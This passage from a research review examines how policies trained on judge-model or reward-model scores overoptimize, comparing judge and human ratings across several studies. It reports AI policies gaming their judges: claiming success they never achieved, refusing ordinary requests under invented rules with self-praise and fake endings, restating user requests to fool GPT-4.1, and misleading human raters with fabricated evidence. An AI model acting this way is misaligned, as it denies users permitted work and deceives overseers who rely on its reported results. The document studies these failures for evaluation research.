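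Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error, but they tested the best-of-n formula fairly strictly. They settled on it using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to $n$ = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably does not describe the very start of training.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias explain in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) why quality at first rises with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The highest of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is roughly $\log n$. For the judge with 75% accuracy, the score therefore rises by about $2d$ and true quality by about $d$. Both are linear in $d$, so selection error alone does not make the quality curve bend downward.

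Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients similarly. They attribute the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the reward model's own score to selection error, and most of $\beta$ to the shift in the reward model's errors. They call these effects regressional and extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not measure the two effects separately, and they found no good formula for the reward model's own score.

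On this reading, retraining the reward model on new labels reduces the bend but leaves selection error unchanged. If developers retrain it in $k$ rounds as the policy moves, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

#### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger reward models led to a higher peak in quality. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Quality therefore rose at about the same initial rate but kept rising for longer. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the optimisation because it started at a higher quality. Its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between the two judges' scores was about the same.

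In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not improve quality at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues trained scalar reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reference judge. Models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more labels, the largest gain in quality grew slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This term increases by only 40% when the data grow from 600 comparisons to 300,000. For the smallest model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The researchers trained no policies and used no human raters.

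All these curves depend on the reference judge being right. Gao and colleagues give an example in which it scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", the correct answer, which the reference judge scored at 0.48. From 100 answers it picked a tornado, which the judge scored at −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the judge scored at 0.55.

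### What carries over to judges that write verdicts

Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used scalar reward models. The selection arithmetic needs only a score with errors, so it should also hold for a mark written by a judge model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, so the curves may be fairly general. It measured quality by GPT-4 win rates, so this evidence also relies on a model's judgements. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

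Written marks are often coarse, which makes selection less effective. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model judge choose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge's marks correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels. Its choices achieved only 21% of the gain from perfect selection, compared with the 47% that the normal model would predict, since in that model a judge with correlation $\rho$ achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the gain.

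Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. The correlation within a prompt was 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible gain that was achieved from 21% to 61%. GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is probably the better guide to a judge's value as a reward.

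When a judge marks on a fixed scale, such as out of 9, the score can't keep rising the way a scalar reward can. Once the policy reaches the maximum, overrating can increase only if true quality falls.

Larger judges helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments too, but a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs is a less reliable guide than its size to how well it trains a policy. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs but often trained worse policies. A judge that reads and writes text may also respond to arguments or instructions in the answer it is scoring. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could.

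## Human raters and model judges compare the same trained policies

Overrating is easiest to see when people and a model judge rate the same set of answers, some written by the policy before training and some after. These experiments tend to be small because human ratings are expensive. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran one in *SOTOPIA-π* on agents that talk to another character to get something from them.

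### Social agents trained on GPT-4's ratings

The conversations take place in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals. In one task, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a weekend trip after she has declined his first invitation. An evaluator scores each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, scored from 0 to 10, measures how fully the character achieved its goal. The others include believability, the effect on the relationship, and respect for social rules.

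Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in two stages. In behaviour cloning, OpenAI's GPT-4 played both characters and then scored the conversations for goal completion, and Mistral learned to imitate the highest-scoring ones. In self-reinforcement, the policy played both characters and trained on the fifth of its own conversations that GPT-4 scored highest for each task. Both stages use ordinary supervised training, so the judge's scores only filter the data. Self-reinforcement is close to best-of-n sampling, except that the policy also learns from the selected conversations.

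For the evaluation, each agent talked to GPT-3.5 in 28 conversations, two for each of 14 difficult tasks. GPT-4 scored these conversations, and so did people, who did not know which character the trained policy was playing. The goal completion scores were:

| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
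| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The full training raised the policy's score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings but by 1.40 points, or 57% as much, in human ratings. GPT-4 overrated the gain by 1.06 points because its error relative to the human ratings grew from 0.36 to 1.42. GPT-4 scored the trained policy almost as high as the GPT-4 agent, while people scored it about a point below that agent and only slightly above GPT-3.5.

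The judge was fairly accurate about differences between ordinary models, but much less accurate about the policy trained on its ratings. Untrained Mistral and the GPT-4 agent, neither of which Wang and colleagues trained, differed by 2.64 points in the judge's ratings and by 2.36 in people's, which is 89% as much. At that rate, the trained policy, which the judge rated 5.71, should have received about 5.1 from people, but it received 4.29. A narrower range of marks from people is unlikely to explain this shortfall, because it would have shrunk the difference between the untrained agents too.

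Most of the overrating came from behaviour cloning, which raised the judge's score by 1.57 points and the human raters' score by 0.66. Adding self-reinforcement raised them by another 0.89 and 0.74, so the human raters confirmed most of that gain. GPT-4 may have given higher scores to conversations that resembled its own, but it overrated its own conversations by only 0.64 points, half as much as it overrated Mistral's imitations of them.

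The human scores for the other character suggest another explanation. GPT-3.5 scored 3.64 when it talked to the GPT-4 agent and 5.55 when it talked to the fully trained policy. The agent itself scored 5.25, and the policy scored 4.29. Wang and colleagues take GPT-3.5's higher score with the policy as a sign that those conversations more often end in an agreement that suits both sides. It could also mean that the policy had learned GPT-4's agreeable manner but gave in too easily, and that the judge scored a friendly ending as success. Goal scores from GPT-4 for both characters would help test this.

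#### The average hides the error

On the average of all seven dimensions, GPT-4 and people agreed almost exactly about the gain.

| Dimension | Gain by GPT-4's scores | Gain by people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 2.46 | 1.40 |
| Knowledge gained | 0.68 | −0.14 |
| Financial and material benefit | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Relationship | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Believability | 0.96 | 2.05 |
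| Social rules | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The judge overrated the gain most on goal completion, the one dimension that Wang and colleagues used to select training data. Selection error would produce this pattern. But the judge also overrated the gain on knowledge, which played no part in the selection, so selection can't be the whole explanation. It underrated the gains on believability and social rules, probably because GPT-4 had little room to report an improvement. For believability, GPT-4 gave untrained Mistral 8.25 out of 10, while people gave it 5.25.

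All of these figures depend on a small sample. The gain in goal completion from people's ratings has a p-value of 0.059, which corresponds to a 95% range from about zero to 2.9 points and so includes the judge's 2.46. However, GPT-4 and people scored the same conversations, so part of this uncertainty affects both gains equally and cancels out of the difference between them, which Wang and colleagues did not test. GPT-4 also scored a larger set of 140 conversations on the same tasks, where its scores showed a gain of only 1.50 points. The 28 conversations that people rated therefore probably favored the trained policy. It is clearer that GPT-4 overrated the gain than by how much, since the amount by which its scores exceeded people's grew for all three trained policies.

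### Later social agents

Several of the same researchers later applied reinforcement learning to the problem in *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o scored each finished conversation and judged how much each utterance had contributed. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these utterance scores from the conversation up to that point, and used its predictions to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. One version rewarded only goal completion, while the full version also rewarded building the relationship and seeking knowledge, partly to reduce reward hacking.

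They compared both versions with a Qwen policy trained by the older SOTOPIA-π method. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's.

| Policy | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

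The full method scored 0.97 points higher than SOTOPIA-π when GPT-4o rated it and 0.48 points higher when people did, so the human gain was again about half. The gap appeared only in the last step. Moving to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.37 and human scores by 0.39. Adding the other two rewards raised GPT-4o's scores by another 0.60 but human scores by only 0.09. The comparison has no error margins, so that 0.09 gain could easily be zero.

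A judge's agreement with people on individual conversations is a poor guide to how much it overrates the gain. GPT-4o agreed best with people about the policy whose gain it overrated most. This is possible because a correlation measures whether the judge and people rank a policy's conversations similarly, and it stays the same if the judge adds a point to every score. In the SOTOPIA-π experiment, where the judge also overrated the gain, the correlation was instead lower for the best trained policy (0.58) than for untrained Mistral (0.76).

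Yu, Qi and colleagues conclude that their improvement does not come from reward hacking. They count an improvement as hacking if it is confined to one conversation partner, tied to one evaluator, or missing from human ratings. Theirs appeared with five partner models and in the ratings of both five model evaluators and people. This is good evidence that the policy improved but weaker evidence of how much, since half of the gain in GPT-4o's scores did not appear in the human scores.

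*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) describes an agent trained in the same environment, with more separation between training and evaluation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was the training judge, and GPT-4o was an outside judge. The agent learned to choose among four depths of reasoning before it spoke. On the hard tasks, GPT-4o's goal score for the Qwen version rose from 7.14 after imitation training to 7.85 after reinforcement learning. Three annotators also compared the agents' dialogues in random order, without knowing which agent had produced each one. On goals, relationships and material benefits, they preferred the final agent to the imitation-trained one, one trained with ordinary GRPO, and an earlier method. The annotators agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons.

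People therefore also found an improvement, but its size is harder to check because GPT-4o gave marks out of 10, while people chose between pairs of dialogues.

### A blinded comparison with four outside judges

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had people and models answer the same question about the same pairs. Their reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. For the rubric score $s_r$, GPT-5 writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt before training starts, and a Qwen judge marks every criterion as met, partly met or not met. For the global score $s_g$, the same judge marks the whole answer out of 10. The code score $s_c$ is the share of explicit constraints, such as a word limit, that programs find satisfied. The reward is

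$$ R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}, $$

or $(s_r + \alpha s_g)/(1 + \alpha)$ if the prompt has no constraints that a program can check. The weight $\alpha$ falls during training, which shifts the reward towards the specific criteria. With $\alpha = 1$, an answer with 0.8 for the rubric, 1 for the constraints and 0.6 overall would receive 0.8.

Weng and colleagues trained four policies this way. For the comparison with human raters, they used the one with the lowest average benchmark score, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Exact checks confirm part of its improvement. On IFEval, where programs test whether answers follow explicit instructions, its success rate rose from 57% to 69%. The reward included similar checks, so some gain there was to be expected. On WritingBench, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores the writing, its score rose from 50.4 to 59.3.

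For the blinded comparison, the policy answered 150 prompts before and after training, 50 each from Arena-Hard-V2, WritingBench and a creative writing benchmark. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B, none of which had been the training judge. The human raters were three unpaid, non-expert volunteers recruited internally. Each judge and rater could prefer either answer or declare a tie. In the table, a win means the judge or rater preferred the trained policy's answer.

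| Rater | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties count half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 38 | 22 | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88 | 40 | 22 | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 85 | 40 | 25 | 70.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93 | 35 | 22 | 73.7% | 80.9% |
| Majority of judges | 95 | 35 | 20 | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Person 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 70.7% | 83.7% |
| Person 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 71.7% | 82.8% |
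| Person 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 68.7% | 85.0% |
| Majority of people | 76 | 61 | 13 | 71.0% | 85.4% |

#### The treatment of ties decides the answer

If only wins count, the majority of judges favoured the trained policy in 63.3% of pairs and the majority of people in 50.7%. Most of this difference comes from ties, which people declared in 40.7% of pairs and the judges in 23.3%, so it exaggerates how much the judges overrate the policy.

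If a tie counts as half a win, the trained policy's win rate is 75.0% with the judges and 71.0% with people. Two equally good policies would each score 50%, so the judges reported a gain of 25 points and people reported 21. With ties excluded, people chose the trained policy slightly more often than the judges did, 85.4% of the time compared with 82.6%.

Counting ties as half a win measures the average gain better than dropping them, because a tie is evidence that training made no noticeable difference to that answer. Dropping ties measures only how often a policy wins when the rater sees a difference. A training method that improved one answer in a hundred and left the rest unchanged would score 100% with ties dropped and 50.5% with ties counted as half.

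The remaining four points are also uncertain, because with 150 pairs each majority figure has a margin of error of five or six points. Taking majorities also widened the difference. Individually, the four judges averaged 72.1% and the three people averaged 70.3%, and GLM-4.7's ratings showed a smaller gain than those of two of the people. The difference in the number of ties is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in the average gain could be.

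Compared with people, the judges' majority had 26 fewer ties, 19 more wins and 7 more losses. The totals don't show which pairs changed category, but the simplest explanation is that the judges broke 26 of the people's ties and favoured the trained policy in 19 of them. The judges may have noticed small improvements that casual readers missed, or they may have overrated the policy by responding to features of style that the training had encouraged. Expert raters could help to distinguish these explanations, and Weng and colleagues say that stronger conclusions would require a larger study with experts.

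The procedure probably accounts for some of the ties as well. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and the result counted as a tie only if the judge declared a tie both times or contradicted itself. People saw each pair once, so an undecided rater had no second chance to form a preference. Instructions also affect how often raters declare a tie. Weng and colleagues' raters could do so whenever neither answer was clearly better, whereas the annotators of the social agents were told to do so only if the differences were truly negligible.

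#### A smaller error than in the social conversations

Human raters confirmed about 84% of the 25-point gain that the judges reported here, compared with roughly half in the two SOTOPIA experiments that used numerical scores. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks, policies and units all differ, but the choice of judge is likely to matter. In the SOTOPIA experiments, GPT-4 or GPT-4o evaluated policies trained on its own ratings, whereas the four judges here had not supplied the reward. They may share some of the training judge's preferences, but the policy had no opportunity to learn their particular errors. Weng and colleagues do not report the training judge's verdicts on the same 150 pairs, which are needed to measure how much the change of judge helped.

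### Earlier experiments in which people confirmed the gain

Researchers had found substantial gains in human ratings before judges of this kind became common. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google trained one summarisation policy on people's preference labels and another on labels from a large language model. People preferred the summaries from the human-label policy to those from the supervised starting model 73% of the time, and those from the model-label policy 71% of the time. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each about equally often. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, but people still preferred them after a correction for length.

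In these runs, a separate reward model was trained on the labels and then used to train the policy. Lee and colleagues also tried a version in which a language model scored each summary directly during training, much as a generative reward model does. People preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 74% of the time. This shows that a model's judgements can produce an improvement that people notice, but not that the model would have measured that improvement correctly.

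*AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford, comes closer to answering that question. They prompted language models to simulate human annotators so they could develop training methods without paying for human labels. To imitate the inconsistency of real annotators, they also flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels at random. They then ran the same training methods twice, once with simulated annotators for both training and evaluation, and once with people in both roles.

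With human annotators, reinforcement learning raised the win rate against an OpenAI model from about 44% to 55%. With simulated annotators, it rose from about 37% to 47%. The simulated annotators were stricter, but the gain was about ten points in both cases, so they mostly underestimated the win rates rather than the improvement.

When humans supplied both the labels and the evaluation, the policy's win rate rose and then fell with further optimisation. The random flips helped the simulated annotators reproduce this pattern. When a single GPT-4 prompt without added noise supplied the labels and the evaluation, the win rate kept rising, so a developer who relied on that judge would have had no warning that further training could make the answers worse.

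### Length, format and claims of success

A judge's preference for long answers makes it overrate the gain only if that preference is stronger than people's and training makes the answers longer. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, was biased towards longer summaries. If people like the extra detail as much as the judge does, the detail is part of the quality they rate. In AlpacaFarm, both people and simulated annotators tended to prefer longer answers.

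Liang, Li and colleagues give an extreme example in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The prompt asks for a 66-word petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One answer has 58 words. The other has 688, treats the request as a misunderstanding, and adds headings such as "Depth and Insight". People gave the short answer 4 out of 5 and the long one 1. A scalar reward model trained on general preference data gave the short answer 0.22 and the long one 0.37. If a policy wrote both answers, GRPO training on the reward model's scores would make the worse one more likely.

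Liang and colleagues trained a much smaller reward model on ratings of individual answers, with a reference answer to compare against. This model scored the short answer 0.82 and the long one 0.45. The example shows how a reward model can score an answer that seems thorough above one that follows the instruction, but one case can't establish how often either model makes such mistakes.

The adaptive social agent showed the same tendency over a whole training run. In early versions, the policy's answers grew longer but its strategy did not improve. The researchers added a reward that falls as an answer exceeds its target length. Without it, the policy used 1,617 tokens per turn instead of 647, and GPT-4o's goal score on the hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.56. The training judge encouraged length that GPT-4o, the outside judge, did not reward on the main measure. GPT-4o's average over all seven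 dimensions barely changed, at 3.54 with the length reward and 3.56 without it.

Policies can also learn to tell the judge that they have succeeded. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* lists the forms of reward hacking that its researchers encountered during their experiments:

- writing "100% GOAL completion" between hash signs in the middle of a conversation
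- praising the conversation as an excellent joint achievement
- claiming a consensus before any discussion has taken place
- ending with a summary of an agreement that the characters never reached

A judge has to infer from the text whether a character achieved its goal, so it can mistake a confident statement of success for evidence. People can usually check the statement against the rest of the conversation, and most would find a hashtag-like announcement of success absurd. The human annotators checked the final agent's dialogues against a list of hacks that the researchers had already noticed, and found none. A subtler false impression of success could still escape this check.

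A trained policy can also easily write at length and claim success on new prompts, but a good negotiating strategy is harder to reuse because it depends on what the other character wants.

### Errors by the human raters

All of these comparisons treat people's verdicts as the truth, but human ratings contain errors of their own. Some are random, and random errors make a gain measured by win rate look smaller. Suppose that the trained policy's answer is better in 80% of pairs, and that raters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will then prefer the trained policy in

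$$ 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\% $$

of pairs. A perfect judge would report 80% and would seem to overrate the gain by six points. The four-point difference in Weng and colleagues' comparison is small enough for an effect like this to produce it.

Researchers can reduce random errors by collecting more ratings, but they still have to decide what to do when raters disagree. In the SOTOPIA-π experiment, two people rated each conversation. If their ratings differed too much, for instance by more than five points on goal completion, the researchers discarded them and collected new ones. This happened for about 20% of the data points. Disagreement was more common over poor conversations, such as those in which a character left abruptly. Replacing the ratings makes the human scores more consistent, but it hides how hard some conversations were to judge.

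Other human errors are systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit them as it exploits a judge model's errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train policies to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes per item to decide whether the answers were correct.

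The trained policies became better at convincing these raters but no better at the tasks. The raters' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming tasks. On the reading questions, the policy learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming tasks, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on other inputs.

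The raters judged that both policies had improved, but the exact checks contradicted them. A judge model that always agreed with these raters would report the same false gain, so comparing it with the raters would reveal no overrating.

Because the raters had limited time, this result is most relevant to answers that are hard to verify. A reader with ten minutes can form a fair opinion of a short story, but may miss an invented quotation from a long text or a rare failure in a program. People's considered preferences are close to what the judge is meant to predict in matters of taste, but for factual advice they are only another estimate of whether the answer is right.

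## A judge study in which the strongest policy had learned to deceive

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, compared the training judge's marks with the reference judge's throughout many runs. This comparison exposed the policies trained on judges that gave an immediate mark, but not those trained on judges that had learned to reason like the reference judge. The researchers found what was wrong with the best of these policies by reading its answers.

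### The judges and their training

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because its reasoning is visible and can serve as training material for other judges. They did not use a Qwen3 model as the reference judge because all their training judges were Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The reference judge scored answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with answers by various language models. This gave about 164,000 marks from 0 to 9. The judges without reasoning learned to predict the mark alone. The judges with reasoning, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost, first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well as its mark. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

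$$ r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}, $$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's mark and $s$ the reference judge's. An invalid mark earned −1. Being one point out therefore costs about 0.01 and giving no valid mark costs nearly 2, which may be why this stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly. Before it, 5–10% of their judgments were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself without stopping. Afterwards less than 1% were.

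In preliminary runs, policies learned to write answers aimed at the judge. Liu and colleagues therefore put markers around each answer in the judge's prompt and added a rule that an answer crafted to get a high score counts as very poor.

They trained three policies, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 further prompts. As training went on, both the training judge and the reference judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 test prompts.

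### Judges that gave an immediate mark

Even the largest judge without reasoning, which had 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall in the reference judge's marks, although it looked accurate on fixed answers. Its agreement with the reference judge on 738 test answers was 87.82 (Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The same model scored 41.73 before it was trained on the reference judge's marks.

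Liu and colleagues tried two remedies for reward hacking with this judge. One was a KL penalty on the Llama policy. The reward hacking was similar at all four weights they tried, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

The other remedy was to give the 14B judge a rubric for each prompt, both during its own training and while it scored the policies. The reference judge wrote the rubrics. They raised the 14B judge's agreement with the reference judge to 89.72, and they raised the untrained model's agreement much more, from 41.73 to 60.90. But the policies trained with the rubric-guided judge still scored well with it and badly with the reference judge.

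A rubric can fail even if the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions with a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with those of the starting model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, judges from the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The policy presumably met the listed criteria at the expense of qualities that the rubric left out. A developer who checked the gain by giving a second judge the training rubric would have missed this problem unless they also asked for an overall comparison without the rubric.

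### Judges that reasoned like the reference judge

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the training judge's scores again rose almost to the maximum, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to produce this result. Policies trained with it peaked higher than those trained with a 1.7B judge without reasoning, and then declined.

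The runs with the larger reasoning judges were a success by the standard of earlier experiments, because the reference score never fell. The only odd feature was the late acceleration, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that the policies had discovered some effective strategy.

They then examined about 100 answers by the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule that forbade what the user had asked for, made the answer appear to have ended, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The social agents trained in SOTOPIA had also claimed successes they had not achieved, but this policy had stopped attempting the task.

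The strategy exploits the fact that a judge must give good marks to justified refusals, since assistants should refuse some requests. The judge had no independent list of rules against which to check the invented one. Liu and colleagues publish one of the reference judge's verdicts on such an answer, in which it treats the invented rule as genuine, finds nothing adversarial and gives the maximum mark.

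In such a case, how much the training judge overrates the gain depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the training judge's average mark rises from 5 to 9 and the reference judge's from 5 to 8.5. Compared with the reference judge, the training judge overrates the gain by half a point. But if readers would have given the original answers a 5 and would give the refusals a 1, quality has fallen by four points, and the training judge overrates the gain by eight points.

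Once Liu and colleagues knew the strategy, they tried to make the reference judge recognise it. They changed the format, content and structure of its prompt, wrote instructions aimed at this pattern, and placed rules in the system message, which takes priority over the rest of the prompt. OpenAI had trained the judge with such attacks in mind, but it still failed to detect the pattern.

### The same strategy on a public benchmark

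Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as an outside judge. The policy's opponent was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 250 creative writing prompts and OpenAI's o3-mini on the 500 hard prompts, which cover subjects such as software and mathematics. The judge, the prompts and the form of the verdict all differed from those in training.

They also trained a second Llama policy, using an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers instead of marking them one at a time. The scores are win rates against the opponent.

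| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise 8B judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, pointwise 4B judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The table has no score for the untrained Llama model, so the exact gain is unknown. But Nemotron, NVIDIA's version of a Llama model about nine times larger, scored only 36.4% and 8.2%, so nearly all of the pairwise policy's 86.2% on hard prompts must come from its training. A developer who saw an 8-billion-parameter model score as well as o3 would have good reason to read some of its answers.

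The policy that refused requests was much less successful on the hard prompts, possibly because the opponent there is stronger. Another possible reason is that GPT-4.1 is instructed to write its own answer before judging the hard prompts, but not before judging creative writing. A judge that has just answered a request is probably harder to persuade that the request was forbidden.

The pairwise policy found a way to deceive GPT-4.1 even though the judge wrote its own answer before grading. In the published example, the policy attempted the task but also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. It surrounded this with repeated signs that the text had ended and praise for its own work. GPT-4.1 treated the extra requirements as the user's, wrote its own answer to fit them, and marked the opponent down for ignoring them.

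The benchmark's style correction adjusts for features such as length and formatting, in case the judge favors long or neatly formatted answers. It cannot detect a false claim about what the user wanted. The scores in the table include this correction, which lowered the pairwise policy's score by only 8 points on creative writing, from 99.2%, and 11 points on the hard prompts, from 97.2%.

These results come from policies trained from Llama. Policies trained from the two Qwen models with pointwise judges scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model. A developer cannot assume that a given policy will learn such a strategy, or that it won't.

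### Where the reasoning judges' advantage came from

Liu and colleagues varied the training of the reasoning judges to find out which part mattered. In one variation, they left out the imitation stage and used reinforcement learning alone, so the judge learned to match the reference judge's marks but developed its own reasoning. In another, they set the reference judge to reason more briefly before the 8B judge imitated it. The judge's reasoning then averaged 43 tokens at low effort and 200 at medium effort, compared with 982 at the usual high effort.

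| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Result of policy training, by the reference judge's marks |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | Reward hacking |
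| 8B, imitated reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 4B, imitated reasoning, high effort | 85.94 | High marks |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, high effort | 89.34 | High marks |

Static agreement does not separate the judges that led to high marks from those that did not. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge more often than any other in the table, yet the reference judge's marks for its policies still fell. The 4B judge with imitated reasoning and the 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone had almost equal agreement, at 85.94 and 85.99, but only one of them led to high marks. The test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data, so they probably contained little resembling invented rules or self-praise.

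Reasoning alone was not enough either, since the judges trained only by reinforcement learning also reasoned before giving a mark. The original Qwen3-4B, told to reason but not trained as a judge, quickly gave its policies higher marks, while the reference judge found only a limited improvement. This may help explain why Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking for stories, where judges that answered directly usually produced better policies. Their reasoning judges were trained only by reinforcement learning, and their reference judge gave its verdict without reasoning.

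Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that detailed supervision of how a judge reaches its mark can be critical. Their results support this if the aim is a high mark from the reference judge, but are less clear about whether imitating that reasoning made the judges better.

One possibility is that training on the reference judge's reasoning made the judges harder to fool. A policy would then have had to give up easy tricks, and after many hundreds of steps it found a difficult one that worked on strong models in general. Another possibility is that the judges copied the reference judge's mistakes along with its reasoning. If the reference judge tends to check whether a request breaks some rule, and accepts whatever rule the answer cites, a judge trained to imitate it will do the same, so a policy that learns to fool the trained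 judge will also fool the reference judge.

Both effects could be present. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 supplied no reasoning to the training judges. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge, so they may share weaknesses. Arena-Hard-V2 also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because its results are more reproducible. They therefore did not test the strategy on a strong judge from another developer.

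### Why a second judge may confirm a false gain

A judge from another developer would have been a better test, though perhaps only slightly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes on labelled pairs of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

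To see what this means for a second opinion, suppose two judges each have an error rate $p$ and their errors have a correlation $\rho$. If the first judge is wrong about a pair, the probability that the second is wrong too is

$$ p + \rho(1 - p). $$

With $p = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, the second judge would miss about 60% of the first one's mistakes, even though it is right 92% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, it would miss only 8% of them. Two such judges would therefore err together 7.4 times as often as independent judges, close to the 7.7 that Hossain and colleagues report for their three.

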